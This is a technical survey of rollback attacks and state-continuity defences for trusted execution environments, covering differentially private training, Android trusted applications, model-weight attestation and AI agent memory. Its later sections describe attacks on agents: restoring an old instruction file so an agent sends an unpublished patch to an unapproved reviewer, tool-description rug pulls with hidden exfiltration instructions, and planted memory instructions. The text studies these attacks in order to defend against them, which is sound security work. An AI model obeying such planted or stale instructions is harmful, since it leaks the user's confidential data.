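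Kirschte and colleagues measured how long the rollback protection takes with a TPM but did not report attacks on it, and their security argument is informal. Setup took 0.5 seconds, and each training call and each recovery took 5 seconds. Most of that time was spent authenticating the TPM's replies, while sealing or opening the state took about a millisecond. This is far slower than with ElephantDP's module, but one call can train thousands of trees. The timing protection can add much more time, since it made training between 1.6 and 69.4 times slower.

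### Why a fixed seed does not prevent forking

A fixed seed stops the host from averaging out the noise, but makes forking more dangerous. Takagi and Hasegawa explain why in their 2025 work on federated learning, in which many phones each train on their own data and send only model updates to a server. The server adds up the updates and applies the noise. In the method they study, the noise in each round is correlated with the noise in earlier rounds, which reduces the total amount needed. Between rounds, the server therefore has to store the source of the noise and a record of which phones have taken part.

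Suppose that the server runs in an enclave and the host forks it before a round. In one copy, the host includes the victim's phone along with phones it controls, which all send zeros. In the other, it includes only its own phones. If *g* is the victim's update and *z* the noise, the host obtains *g* + *z* from one copy and *z* from the other, and subtracts:

(*g* + *z*) − *z* = *g*.

The victim's update is now exposed with no noise at all, after only two runs.

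Keeping the state only in memory does not solve the problem either. The host can claim the enclave has crashed and restart training with the honest phones, while secretly continuing the old run with phones it controls. Because the noise is correlated, those extra rounds reveal more about the earlier rounds.

### Letting clients audit the server

Takagi and Hasegawa considered using a TPM to record the latest state, but an enclave cannot tell whether the TPM that answers is in its own machine or in another one that the attacker controls. They use the phones instead. The server keeps a chain of signed records, one for each round, and each record names the phones that will audit the next round. A round proceeds as follows:

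1. The host starts an enclave and gives it the chain.
2. The enclave sends the named auditors an attestation that includes a digest of the chain.
3. Each auditor verifies the attestation and checks that it has never approved a round that continues from this digest. If so, it signs.
4. Once enough auditors have signed, the enclave adds a record to the chain and names the next auditors, whom it picks at random.
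5. Only then does it collect the updates and release their noisy sum.

If the host supplies an old chain, the auditors named in its last record have already approved the next round. Honest auditors refuse to approve another one, so the enclave never reaches step 5. If an enclave crashes, the host can start a new one from the latest chain.

Corrupted auditors could approve both branches of a fork, so the number of signatures required matters. Suppose there are 129 auditors and 86 must sign. Any two sets of 86 share at least 43 auditors, so a fork needs at least 43 corrupted ones. If 10 percent of all phones are corrupted, a random selection of 129 contains about 13 corrupted auditors. A higher threshold would make a fork harder, but rounds would also be more likely to fail because too many phones go offline.

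Takagi and Hasegawa consider a training run with 10 million phones and 10,000 rounds, in which 10 percent of phones are corrupted and another 10 percent of those available drop out. They calculate that 129 auditors per round would keep the chance of a successful fork over the whole run to at most about one in 100 million. Each audit sends a phone about 5 kilobytes, and the average phone would perform 0.13 audits in the entire run. The enclave needs only about 700 lines of trusted code, not counting libraries and the code that adds up the updates.

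The calculation assumes a limit on the share of corrupted phones, so it depends on a trustworthy list of the phones' public keys. A company that could add a few million fake phones to the list could approve its own forks. Low availability also increases the risk, because the host chooses the pool from which the enclave draws auditors. If only half of all phones are online, the host can put all its corrupted phones in the pool, so if 10 percent of all phones are corrupted, 20 percent of the candidates can be. The design also assumes that the TEE is secure. It suits an app with millions of users, but a project with five hospitals has too few clients for random selection to help.

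### Anchoring a one-terabyte checkpoint

Large neural networks train for weeks on many processors, and the training program regularly saves a checkpoint so it can resume after a failure. A checkpoint contains the model's weights and the optimizer state, the running information that the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. If the host restores an old checkpoint, it undoes all training since that checkpoint was saved. Under differential privacy, it can also make privacy budget that was already used available again.

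The module's work does not grow with the model, because a SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes long whether the checkpoint is a megabyte or a terabyte. The digest therefore fits in a TPM or a Nimble ledger. Computing it is the slow part. Assuming each stream hashes 2 gigabytes per second, a one-terabyte checkpoint takes 500 seconds with a single stream and about 31 seconds with 16 parallel streams. If training stops for this after every half hour of work, it takes about 28 percent longer with one stream and 1.7 percent longer with 16. The program also has to hash the checkpoint again when loading it.

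*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to audit fine-tuning that splits each block of numbers into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel on the GPU, and then hashes the list of chunk hashes. Recording weights, optimizer states and intermediate results this way added 11 to 36 percent to training time for models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

The program might not need a separate hash, because sealing already authenticates every chunk. It could seal each chunk together with its position and a random identifier for the whole checkpoint, and record only that identifier in the module. Chunks from an older checkpoint would then have the wrong identifier. But only someone with the sealing key could verify the checkpoint this way, so an outside auditor would still need a digest.

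### Why recovery is harder for neural networks

MammothDP's recovery rule requires a second run to produce the same result, which is difficult on GPUs. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, compared calculations on a GPU with the same calculations in a CPU's TEE. The results differed slightly even when nobody had cheated, because the two processors add and round numbers in different orders. A replay on identical hardware can come closer to the original result, but some GPU operations have no deterministic version. ElephantDP avoids this problem by saving the result before releasing it, but an attacker can still time the computation repeatedly.

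The training system of Ge and colleagues also depends on fresh state. An untrusted GPU does most of the work, while a program in a TEE adds the noise and checks a random 10 percent of the steps. A company that cheats on 50 steps escapes detection with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. After a failed check, the program stops and records the failure in its sealed state, but only "when persistent sealed storage and rollback protection are available".

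Without rollback protection, the company could restore the state from just before the failed check and try again. If the program saved its state after every step, each attempt to cheat would succeed with probability 0.9, so the company would need about 56 attempts on average to cheat successfully 50 times. It could therefore evade the random checks with a few restarts.

Engineers also return to earlier checkpoints deliberately, for example when training becomes unstable. A freshness check has to allow these authorised rollbacks without restoring the privacy budget, because the earlier releases have already leaked information. MammothDP seals the model and the budget together, so a large training system would have to separate them and roll back only the model.

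### No system yet for checkpoint freshness

As of December 2026, no published system appears to enforce the freshness of terabyte-scale training checkpoints. Confidential computing on GPUs does not provide this protection. The safeguards described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) cover data in use (weights in GPU memory and on the links between chips), not files saved to disk.

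The closest systems record training so that someone can check it later. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scientist combines the hashes of each epoch's checkpoints (an epoch is one pass through the data) into a single hash and puts it on a ledger. A verifier then repeats randomly chosen parts of the training and compares the results. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) builds a signed, append-only chain of records covering every training step. With this chain, training a model with about 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long.

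These records can show that a model came from the declared training, but they do not stop a program from resuming from an old checkpoint. To prevent this, the program would have to compare its checkpoint with the latest record in a state continuity module each time it starts. Nimble could supply such a record in milliseconds, so almost all of the delay would come from reading and verifying the checkpoint.

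## Old but Validly Signed Versions: Android Applications and Model Weights

A host can bring back old software as well as old data. When a developer fixes a flaw and releases a new version, the signature on the old one stays valid, so anyone who kept a copy can try to run it again. The same is true of finished AI models. A saved guess count is stale as soon as the program saves the next one, but an old software version may remain acceptable for years, until someone withdraws it.

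### Version numbers on Android phones

Most Android phones have a TEE built on Arm's TrustZone. It runs small programs called trusted applications, which check PINs and fingerprints, manage keys and decrypt protected films. The phone keeps these programs as signed files in ordinary storage, and Android passes them to the TEE as needed. An attacker who controls Android can therefore supply an old file with a known flaw.

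To prevent this, each file can include a version number that the signature covers. OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone, can use the phone's replay-protected memory block to protect a record of the highest number it has accepted for each application. When Android supplies a file, OP-TEE verifies the signature and compares the numbers:

- If the file's number is lower than the recorded one, OP-TEE refuses the file.
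- If the numbers are equal, it loads the application.
- If the file's number is higher, it loads the application and raises the recorded number.

The developer has to raise the version number when fixing a flaw, because the phone accepts both the corrected file and the faulty one if their numbers are the same. The phone raises its recorded number only when it first loads the newer file, so an attacker who prevents that can keep using the old file.

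### Old applications on fully updated phones

Busch, Mao and Payer, in *Spill the TeA* (2024), measured how often phone makers use version numbers in this way. They collected 1,330 firmware images for 51 phone models from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion, which together had more than 65 percent of the Android market. The images contained 35,541 trusted applications, including repeats across images. They then looked for versions with any of 37 publicly known vulnerabilities.

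| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable copies across all images | 2,582 |
| Increases in a version number | 190 |
| Applications where an increase blocked a vulnerable version | 22 |
| Vulnerable applications that the latest firmware did not block | 265 |
| Phone models with at least one of these | 29 of 51 |

All 190 version number increases were on Samsung phones. BeanPod, the TEE in some Xiaomi and Transsion phones, uses a file format with no version number.

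Nevertheless, 16 of the 22 Samsung models were exposed, compared with 13 of the 29 from other makers. This is poor evidence that the others are safer, because the researchers could count only publicly known flaws. They knew of no such flaws on Xiaomi's Qualcomm-based phones, but the one they tested, a Redmi Note 11, loaded every old application they gave it.

When Samsung did block a known flaw, the update came an average of 99 days after the flaw became public. Removing a faulty application from the firmware does not stop a phone from loading an old copy. Xiaomi removed one from the Note 11S firmware in 2022, but Busch and colleagues found that the phone could still load the vulnerable version from 2021.

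Raising an application's version number on only some phones can make the others easier to attack. Samsung did this for a video-protection application on the Galaxy A10 but not on the S10, A40 or S20, which use the same code. An attacker who notices the increase learns which application to examine on the other three. The same could happen between manufacturers, since Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi share 14 applications from the chip maker MediaTek, but the study found no clear case.

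To test whether old versions were usable in practice, the researchers took four fully updated phones and gave themselves full control of Android, as an attacker would first have to do. They then broke into applications in two different TEEs:

- On a Galaxy S10, which uses Samsung's TEEGRIS, they loaded an old copy-protection application and followed a published exploit.
- On a Redmi 9A, which uses BeanPod, they exploited an application that the phone's own firmware did not include. They had taken it from another model's firmware.

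In both cases they gained control over which instruction the application executed next. This gave them control of only that application, not the whole TEE, but earlier attackers have used such applications as a way into the rest. The S10 did refuse one vulnerable application because Samsung had raised its version number.

Samsung told the researchers that models released after the Galaxy S22 have rollback prevention. It said it could not extend this to the vulnerable phones they reported, because the change required a very large update. The study had already found regular increases on the S21 and S22. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and MediaTek had not replied by the time of publication.

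Google avoids the problem on the Pixel 6 and later models by shipping trusted applications only as part of the signed firmware, which rules out third-party ones. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, a more recent paper, treats it as a basic requirement that a device refuse all versions older than the one it has installed. The paper also states that no commercial TEE securely supports the whole software life cycle.

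### How Modelwrap ties an enclave to its weights

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while it answers requests. The developer can therefore put a digest of the weights in the software that attestation covers, and make that software refuse to load any others. A valid attestation then shows which weights the enclave can load.

When the program checks the digest matters. If it verifies the whole file and then reads it again to load it, the host can swap the file between the two reads. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in TEEs, explains in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* how its tool Modelwrap avoids this by checking every read. It works as follows:

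1. Modelwrap downloads a fixed version of the weights and packs them into a read-only disk image.
2. It divides the image into blocks of 4 kilobytes and computes a 32-byte hash of each. It packs these hashes into blocks, hashes those blocks in turn, and continues until a single root hash remains.
3. The operator puts the root hash in the enclave's configuration. The processor's measurement at start-up covers a digest of this configuration.
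4. Whenever the model server reads from the disk, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes the block and checks it against the tree, up to the root. If anything differs, the read fails.

Each block of the tree has room for 4,096/32 = 128 hashes, so every level is 128 times smaller than the one below. Weights of 140 gigabytes fill about 34.2 million blocks. Their hashes fill 267,029 blocks, the hashes of those fill 2,087, and the next two levels need 17 and 1. Checking a data block from scratch therefore takes five hash computations instead of 34 million. The tree adds

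1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127,

or about 0.8 percent, to the size of the image, which matches Tinfoil's measurements.

Packing a 554-gigabyte model took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading weights from a fast disk took about 80 percent longer with the checks than without them. The server normally has this delay only once, when it starts, because the weights then stay in the GPU's memory.

Anyone can repeat the packing for a public model and compare the root hash. For a private model, customers can see that the root hash stays the same between requests, but they have to trust the developer about which model it represents.

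### Which release a client accepts

Modelwrap proves which weights an enclave uses, but the operator of the model service decides which weights are current. To change the weights, the operator puts a new root hash in the configuration and publishes a new release, as Tinfoil's *Model weights* describes. An automated process then calculates the measurements that a genuine enclave should have, signs them and records them in a public log run by Sigstore, a software-signing project.

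The enclave checks the weights against the root hash, and the customer's client checks the enclave against a published release. An old release stays in the log and its signature remains valid, so an enclave with old weights can pass both checks unless the client requires a newer release.

Tinfoil's software has used different rules for this. In January 2026, Tinfoil's client library looked up the latest release on GitHub and compared the enclave with it (Tinfoil, 2026). Tinfoil's inference service passes requests to its model enclaves through a router that also runs in an enclave. According to Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture*, the router also looks up the latest release and repeats its check periodically, so once version 2 is out, it should stop using an enclave with version 1 at its next check.

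A newer client, still in beta, has a looser default. According to Tinfoil's documentation, the client accepts any release with a current "freshness witness", even if a later release exists. A witness is evidence that expires after seven days by default. A customer can require a particular release by specifying its tag or digest, but that release still needs a current witness.

Looking up the latest release may not prevent a rollback. The client may fetch release data through a cache that Tinfoil runs, and Tinfoil points out that a cache can withhold data but cannot forge it. If no signed statement identifies the latest release, the cache could hide version 2 and present version 1, whose signature is genuine. If witnesses had expiry dates, this would work only until version 1's last witness expired.

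### Releasing keys to approved enclaves

Developers of proprietary models also have to keep the weights secret from the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) presents a design for this. Anthropic is an AI developer, and Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular. Loading a model takes four steps:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights, puts them in ordinary cloud storage, and leaves the decryption key with a key management service.
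2. The enclave starts and sends the service an attestation that includes a new public key.
3. The service checks that its policy allows this enclave. If so, it encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads the model.

The owner sets the policy for what may run, and the key service enforces it. But the enclave is a general-purpose loader that can run many models. Its attestation identifies the loader, not the weights, and the design has no weight digest or version check. If the owner leaves version 1's key in the service, the host can give an approved loader the old encrypted file, and the loader will run it. Running an old model does not violate the design's main purpose of keeping weights and user data secret.

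Pattern Labs and Anthropic do address old versions of the loader, in what their paper calls a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. If the owner retires a loader because of a security flaw but forgets to remove it from the policy, an attacker can start the old loader, obtain the key, and use the flaw to steal the weights. This closely resembles the attacks on Android phones, except that the mistake is leaving an entry in the policy rather than failing to raise a version number.

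The protection also depends on who can change the policy. If the key service runs in the owner's cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can approve any program. The owner can instead run the key service in a TEE. But if that service saves its policy on the host's disk, the host can roll the policy back to a version that still permits the flawed loader. To prevent this, the service would need its own state continuity module or would have to keep the policy in the memory of an enclave that never stops.

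### Two signed versions of one model

Suppose a developer releases version 1 of a model, and users discover a phrase that makes it ignore its safety training. Version 2 fixes this. The developer has signed both. A dishonest host that wants to exploit the flaw, or has been paid to, offers version 1 to three clients with different rules:

| The client accepts | Version 1 | Version 2 | A later version 3 |
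|---|---|---|---|
| Any model the developer has signed | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Only version 2's digest | Refused | Accepted | Refused until the customer changes the digest |
| Only the version in a current record | Refused | Accepted until version 3 replaces it | Accepted once the record lists it |

The first client uses model signing as designed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the aim as detecting tampering and confirming that a model is exactly what its creator intended. Version 1 passes because it was what the developer intended at the time.

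Pinning a digest reliably protects the second client from version 1, but only because the customer chose the digest after the fix. A customer who had pinned version 1 would keep accepting the flawed model and refuse the corrected one. Pinning suits a hospital that has tested one version and wants no unannounced changes, as long as someone there follows the developer's security notices. The customer also has to store the digest where the host cannot replace it.

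The third client needs a record that the host cannot roll back, such as a Nimble ledger, and must send a nonce with each query. If the record is unreachable, the client must refuse every version. The client also has to trust whoever can update the record. If the company running the service can update it, the company can make version 1 current again without the developer's agreement.

Expiring statements reduce the number of queries but delay the effect of a withdrawal. Suppose a client accepts each statement for seven days. The service certifies version 1 at noon on 1 June, and the developer withdraws it an hour later. The host can continue to present version 1 until noon on 8 June. With a one-hour limit, the statement would expire about when the developer withdrew the version, but any service outage longer than an hour would stop every client.

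### Withdrawing a version that is already running

A change to the key service's policy affects only later requests for keys. An enclave that has already received version 1's key has the weights in memory and can keep answering. The host decides when to shut the enclave down, so the owner cannot rely on a restart. Clients would refuse to connect if they consult a current record, but would notice nothing if they accept any signed version.

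One way to limit this is to make the loader renew its permission from the key service, with a new nonce, after every 1,000 requests. If the host blocked the renewal messages, the enclave would stop after at most 1,000 more requests. An expiry time would be less reliable, because an enclave may have to get the time from its host. The white paper does not propose such renewals, and they would make the model depend on the key service being available.

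The key service also needs a way to distinguish the two versions. With a general-purpose loader, both produce the same attestation, so the key service cannot use attestation to allow version 2 and refuse version 1. The owner could encrypt each version with a separate key and delete version 1's key, or put the root hash of the weights in the measured configuration, as Modelwrap does. With the second method, each version has its own measurement, and the policy can list version 2's measurement and omit version 1's.

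None of this recovers a key or weights that have already leaked. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker may steal encrypted weights and keep them until they can be decrypted. If a flawed loader has leaked version 1's key, anyone with the encrypted file can run the model outside a TEE indefinitely. Withdrawal still protects customers who check what they are connecting to.

### Adapters that change after deployment

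Operators often change a model by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights that alters its behaviour without changing the main weights. A digest of the main weights does not cover the adapter. If the developer fixes the flaw in version 1 with an adapter instead of a new model, the host could remove the fix by restoring an older adapter, and the main weights would still pass every check.

The operator can treat each adapter as read-only and add its digest to the attested configuration. Every change then needs a new release and usually a restart, which is acceptable for monthly updates but not for an adapter that learns from each day's conversations.

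An adapter that changes often has to be on writable storage, where the usual rollback problem applies. Tinfoil offers writable encrypted volumes and states that they are not protected against the restoration of an older copy. The attestation measurement does not cover them either, so an adapter on such a volume could be out of date without the client being able to tell.

Checking the adapter and the main weights separately still lets the host mix versions. With two signed versions of the model and three signed adapters, the host can choose among six combinations, and the developer may have tested only one of them. The record of the current version should therefore contain a single digest that covers both parts. An adapter that changes daily would need a new entry each day, which a ledger such as Nimble can easily handle.

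### Rebound: a recorded return to an old version

If a new release crashes, the quickest repair is often to restore the previous one. Systems that enforce state continuity, however, treat every return to old state as an attack. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) presents Rebound, which allows an authorised rollback by recording it as a new step forward.

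Keeping a list of old releases beside an ordinary rollback-protected system does not achieve the same result, because the system guarantees only that the current state is fresh, and the list is on the host's storage. If an administrator withdrew release 4 last week because of a security flaw, the host can supply an earlier list that still includes it, with a valid seal, and the administrator may pick release 4. Burke and colleagues call this a second-order rollback attack.

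Rebound prevents it by protecting the history together with the current state. A small trusted program, the reference monitor, maintains three append-only hash trees. One lists all versions of every object, one lists named snapshots, and one is an audit log. The monitor combines their root hashes into

*R* = *H*(*H*ᵥ ∥ *H*ₛ ∥ *H*ₗ),

and seals *R* together with the value of a monotonic counter. It checks every old version, snapshot and log entry against the latest *R*, so a list from last week fails.

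Suppose release 7 crashes and an administrator wants release 6 back:

1. The monitor logs the request, with the administrator's identity and reason.
2. It checks that release 6 is in the history and that nobody has withdrawn it.
3. It adds a new entry, number 8, which contains release 6's digest and a pointer to the original entry.
4. It logs the completion, seals the new *R* with the next counter value, and advances the counter.

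The state is new even though its content is old. The seal from when release 6 was first current remains stale, so a host that restores that seal still fails the check. If a crash interrupts these steps, the monitor uses Ariadne's method of advancing the counter by two, so that no half-finished entry can become current.

An administrator withdraws a release by adding a permanent marker called a tombstone, after which the monitor will not return to that release. Operators can delete the release's content to save space while keeping the record that it existed.

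Burke and colleagues tested Rebound with GitLab CI, a system that builds and deploys software automatically, on virtual machines with AMD SEV-SNP. They used the database SQLite, a ten-line test program, and llama2.c, which runs small language models. Each release consisted of 5 to 25 objects, such as container images and configuration files. Rebound added less than a second to building and deploying the two smaller programs, and about 10 seconds to the 220 seconds that SQLite took. A rollback took about 20 seconds, and Rebound accounted for less than one second of that.

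Operations take longer as the history grows. After about 100 releases of 25 objects, each operation took between half a second and a second per object, which would be 12 to 25 seconds for a full release. Burke and colleagues attribute much of this delay to the hash-tree library they used. The delay hardly matters for software that changes a few times a day, but it would be too long for a busy database.

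Rebound records the actions of authorised people but does not check whether those actions are appropriate. A malicious administrator can restore a poor release or withdraw a good one, though the log will show who did it. Requiring two or three people to approve these changes would help, but the paper leaves such rules to future work. The security argument is informal and assumes a sound counter. The deployment job must also comply with the monitor's decision. In the paper's workflow, the job deploys the old release before submitting it to Rebound for recording, so a withdrawn release could start running before the monitor rejects it. Recording the release before deploying it would avoid this.

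### Using Rebound for model releases

The GitLab test covered software releases, not model weights, so Rebound's suitability for models is inferred from its design. It looks suitable because the monitor handles digests and its work does not depend on the size of the content. The catalogue could hold the root hash that Modelwrap computes, and an enclave or client would accept only weights that match the hash in the latest entry.

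Suppose version 2 of the model, which fixed the safety flaw, turns out to garble long documents. If the developer has put a tombstone on version 1, the monitor refuses to restore that version, and the operator has to keep version 2 running or wait for version 3. Without a tombstone, the operator can return to version 1 under a new entry. Customers can then see that the return was deliberate, who approved it and why, and decide whether to accept a model with a known flaw.

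Someone with permission to publish could apparently get around the tombstone by submitting version 1's weights as a new release, because the tombstone applies to the catalogue entry, not its content. Rebound's audit procedure would reveal this afterwards, since it reports when each digest first appeared. The monitor would have to compare every new release's digest with those of all withdrawn releases to prevent it.

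Returning to an old model would also take longer than the 20 seconds in the GitLab test, because the server has to read hundreds of gigabytes from disk and verify every block. An operator who needs to return faster could keep a reserve enclave running the previous version, but would have to shut it down, or stop clients from accepting it, as soon as the developer withdrew that version.

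## ElephantAgent and Omega: Keeping an Agent's Memory Current

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools, such as a file editor or a payment service. The model's weights usually stay the same between sessions, so the agent stores what it has learned about its user and its work in files. It reads these files back into the model's context, which is the text the model works from. A host that restores last week's files can therefore change what the agent does without altering the model or the program.

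### What counts as memory

ElephantAgent, a 2026 protocol by Jin and colleagues, protects four kinds of content:

- Instructions, such as the system prompt and a project's rules.
- The transcript of past queries, tool results and answers.
- The agent's notes, along with any other files the user chooses to protect.
- Tool descriptions, which give each tool's name, purpose, inputs, outputs and permissions.

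The model chooses which tool to use, and how to use it, based on the tools' descriptions. Many of these descriptions come from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and a server can change its descriptions at any time.

If *T*ₜ stands for the tool descriptions after *t* queries, and *I*ₜ, *R*ₜ and *A*ₜ for the instructions, transcript and notes, the protected state and its digest are

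*C*ₜ = (*T*ₜ, *I*ₜ, *R*ₜ, *A*ₜ), *h*ₜ = *H*(*C*ₜ).

A fixed encoding ensures that the same content always produces the same digest. *C*ₜ excludes ordinary workspace files, such as build outputs and logs, because builds and running services rewrite them between queries.

### An old file that approves the wrong reviewer

Suppose an organisation has two services that review security patches. Reviewer-A belongs to an outside vendor and Reviewer-B is internal. Their tools have identical descriptions, so only the project's instruction file, AGENTS.md, tells the agent which one to use. The attack works as follows:

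1. Version 1 of the file approves Reviewer-A.
2. Version 2 withdraws that approval for confidential data and allows unpublished patches to go only to Reviewer-B.
3. The host stops the agent, restores the files saved under version 1, and restarts it.
4. A user asks the agent to submit an unpublished patch to the currently authorised reviewer. The agent reads version 1 and sends the whole patch to Reviewer-A.

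Jin and colleagues tested the rollback on DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program for running agents, with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The patch reached Reviewer-A in all ten trials. They also tested a "rug pull", in which a tool's provider gets a harmless description approved and later adds a hidden instruction to send the provider internal notes. That worked in five of ten trials, and the model's safety training blocked the rest. The training did not block the rollback because the model was following its own organisation's genuine instructions.

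### Why filters and signatures miss it

The researchers ran both attacks against five existing defences. The table shows how many of ten trials leaked the data:

| System | What it checks | Rug pull | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness alone | Nothing extra | 5 | 10 |
| A-MemGuard | Whether memories lead to consistent reasoning | 10 | 7 |
| Tool Result Parsing | Whether tool results contain more than the task needs | 8 | 10 |
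| ACE | How information flows through a plan | 0 | 10 |
| MCP tool pinning | Whether tool descriptions match approved hashes | 0 | 10 |
| MemLineage | Who wrote each memory and what it came from | 10 | 10 |
| ElephantAgent | Whether the whole state is the latest | 0 | 0 |

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) explains that A-MemGuard compares the lines of reasoning that different memories produce and drops those that deviate from the consensus. An old instruction file need not deviate, because the host restores the rest of the memory from the same date. A-MemGuard stopped the leak in three of ten trials, because its language model happened to classify the old policy as unsafe for the task. With so few trials, its true failure rate under this attack could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

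Tool pinning failed because the host restored the approved hashes together with the old policy. The hashes would have matched anyway, since Reviewer-A's description had never changed.

Signatures fail for the same reason as sealing. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system in which the writer signs each memory entry and an append-only log records it. When the agent retrieves an entry, the system verifies the signature, checks that the log contains the entry, and looks up how far to trust its source. Version 1 of AGENTS.md passes all three checks because an authorised person wrote it. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log but leaves the original in place, so an entry's presence in the log does not show that it still applies. Checking for deletion markers would help only if the log were current, and the host can restore an old log along with the old entries.

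This result does not show that MemLineage fails at its own task, because Ouyang and Hou exclude a compromised host from their threat model. They also had not released their code, so Jin and colleagues tested a version written by someone else.

### One query under ElephantAgent

ElephantAgent runs the agent in a TEE together with a program called the Context Guard. The record of the latest state is in a ledger based on Nimble, on other machines. At first use, the user approves the initial tools and memory, and the guard records their digest as entry 0. Suppose the ledger has since reached entry 7. The next query takes six steps:

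1. Check. The guard reads the tool descriptions and memory, computes their digest, and requests the latest ledger entry with a new nonce. It stops unless the number and the digest both match. It keeps the checked content in protected memory, so the host cannot swap the files afterwards.
2. Run. The model makes a plan and the agent calls the tools. The guard records the query, the plan, and each call with its result.
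3. Preview. From these records, the guard works out what the memory will contain after the query and computes the new digest. It does not change any local files yet.
4. Seal. The guard saves a sealed pending record that contains the number 8, the new digest and the recorded actions.
5. Commit. It sends the number and the digest to the ledger, which accepts entry 8 only if its latest entry is 7. The guard then verifies the signed receipt.
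6. Write. It updates the local files, adds entry 8 to a sealed local history, and deletes the pending record.

After a crash, the guard compares the pending record with the ledger:

| Crash | Latest ledger entry | Pending record | After the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| During steps 1 to 3 | 7 | None | The agent continues from state 7, and the user has to repeat the query |
| Between steps 4 and 5 | 7 | 8 | The guard discards the record and continues from state 7 |
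| Between steps 5 and 6 | 8 | 8 | The guard writes the files and continues from state 8 |
| During step 6 | 8 | 8 | The guard repairs any half-written files and completes the local history |

The same comparison settles whether a commit succeeded when the network loses the ledger's reply.

The agent can recover from a power cut after the commit because the disk already holds everything needed to produce state 8. Memoir would recover by processing the input again, but a language model may answer the same query differently the second time. ElephantAgent therefore saves what the agent did and repeats only the file updates.

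A malicious host can still delete the pending record after step 5. State 8 is then lost and the agent cannot continue, so this is rollback detection rather than resistance in Chu and colleagues' terms. If the host also deletes the sealed history, the agent has to start afresh, and the user must approve whatever files it finds. The host could then offer version 1 of AGENTS.md, and the protection would depend on the user noticing that it is the old version.

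The host could also start two copies of the agent from state 7. The ledger accepts only one entry 8, so the slower copy fails to commit and stops. But tools run in step 2, before the commit, so the slower copy may already have acted on the outside world. A crash after a tool runs but before the commit can also cause an outside action to happen twice.

### How a user changes the instructions

Users sometimes edit AGENTS.md themselves. The guard cannot tell such an edit from tampering, so the user has to approve it. Each approval specifies the file and its exact text before and after the change.

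When the user replaces version 1 with version 2, the guard checks that the file now contains exactly version 2 and keeps the approval. The ledger's digest still covers version 1, so at the next query the guard puts version 1 back in a temporary copy of the state and checks that copy against the ledger. If it matches, the agent runs the query under version 2, and the guard commits the edit with the query's results. A host cannot reuse an old approval after a later edit, because the approval's "before" text no longer matches the latest state.

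Until that query completes, however, the ledger still lists version 1 as current, and the guard keeps the approval only in its own memory. Under the published algorithms, a host that crashed the agent just after the approval could restore version 1, and the next check would pass. This does not contradict the security proof, in which an edit takes effect only once a completed query includes it. But someone who withdraws a reviewer's approval would expect the change to apply at once. Running a harmless query straight after the edit, and making sure it completes, would prevent this rollback.

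### Tests on the mechanism itself

A digest check is useful only if the model receives exactly the content that the guard checked. DeepSeek Harness reads AGENTS.md by itself and reloads it during a task, so Jin and colleagues replaced its loader with one that the guard controls. The harness also did other work after a request was inspected and before it was sent, which left time for a tool to change. In four controlled tests, the harness sent the changed version every time, but it never did so after the researchers added a final check at dispatch.

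They then attacked ElephantAgent in 14 ways, ten times each. They altered memory files, replayed and forged ledger messages, set up a false ledger, crashed the guard after a commit, and restored old copies of the local history. All 140 attempts failed, and every interrupted update completed when the agent resumed.

A digest comparison gives the same result every time, so the small sample of ten trials is less of a concern than it would be for a filter that relies on a language model's judgement. The main uncertainty is whether the tests missed a path into the model's context. The researchers found the paths by reading the source code of one harness, and another harness would need the same work. The guard is about 12,000 lines long, roughly five times the length of Nimble's trusted code, and customers also have to trust the harness that runs beside it.

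The tests ran the ledger's five nodes on only two virtual machines, three on one and two on the other. Three nodes are a majority, so if the machine running three had crashed, the service would have stopped until someone reconfigured it. An attacker who broke that machine's isolation could have signed an old state. A real deployment would need to spread the nodes over more machines. The tests used Intel Xeon 6 processors with TDX, which TEE.fail affects, but did not include a physical attack or a forged attestation.

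### What the check costs

The performance tests used five coding tasks, from a small bug fix to new features for a query engine of about 840 lines. The agent completed all 50 trials both with and without protection. After adjusting for random variation in the model's response time, ElephantAgent took 2% to 7% longer than the original harness. On the hardest task, the median time rose from 54.0 to 55.9 seconds. The ledger added about 60 milliseconds per trial, and most of the added time came from encoding, hashing and saving the state locally.

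That local work grows with the size of the memory, because the guard processes the entire memory at every query. A step took 45 milliseconds instead of 22 with 733 kilobytes of state, and 97 instead of 23 with 2.9 megabytes. If the trend continued, 100 megabytes would add more than two seconds to each step.

Storage can grow even faster, because the test system saved a full snapshot after every query. If an agent's memory grew by 10 kilobytes per query, it would have 10 megabytes of memory after 1,000 queries but about 5 gigabytes of snapshots. The protocol allows less frequent snapshots. Jin and colleagues also suggest a hash chain for the transcript, so that the guard would have to process only the new part.

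### Current memory can still be harmful

ElephantAgent verifies that the memory is the latest version the agent produced, but not that its content is trustworthy. An attacker who controls a web page or a tool can insert text through the agent's normal memory updates, and ElephantAgent will then protect that text like any other. *PerMIT* (2026) cites an attack called Trojan Hippo, which uses a single untrusted tool call to plant an instruction that takes effect only in a later session.

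Digest checks and content filters therefore catch different problems:

| State of the memory | Digest check | Content filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old but genuine | Refuses it | Usually passes it |
| Altered on the disk | Refuses it | May notice |
| Current, with a planted instruction | Passes it | May notice |

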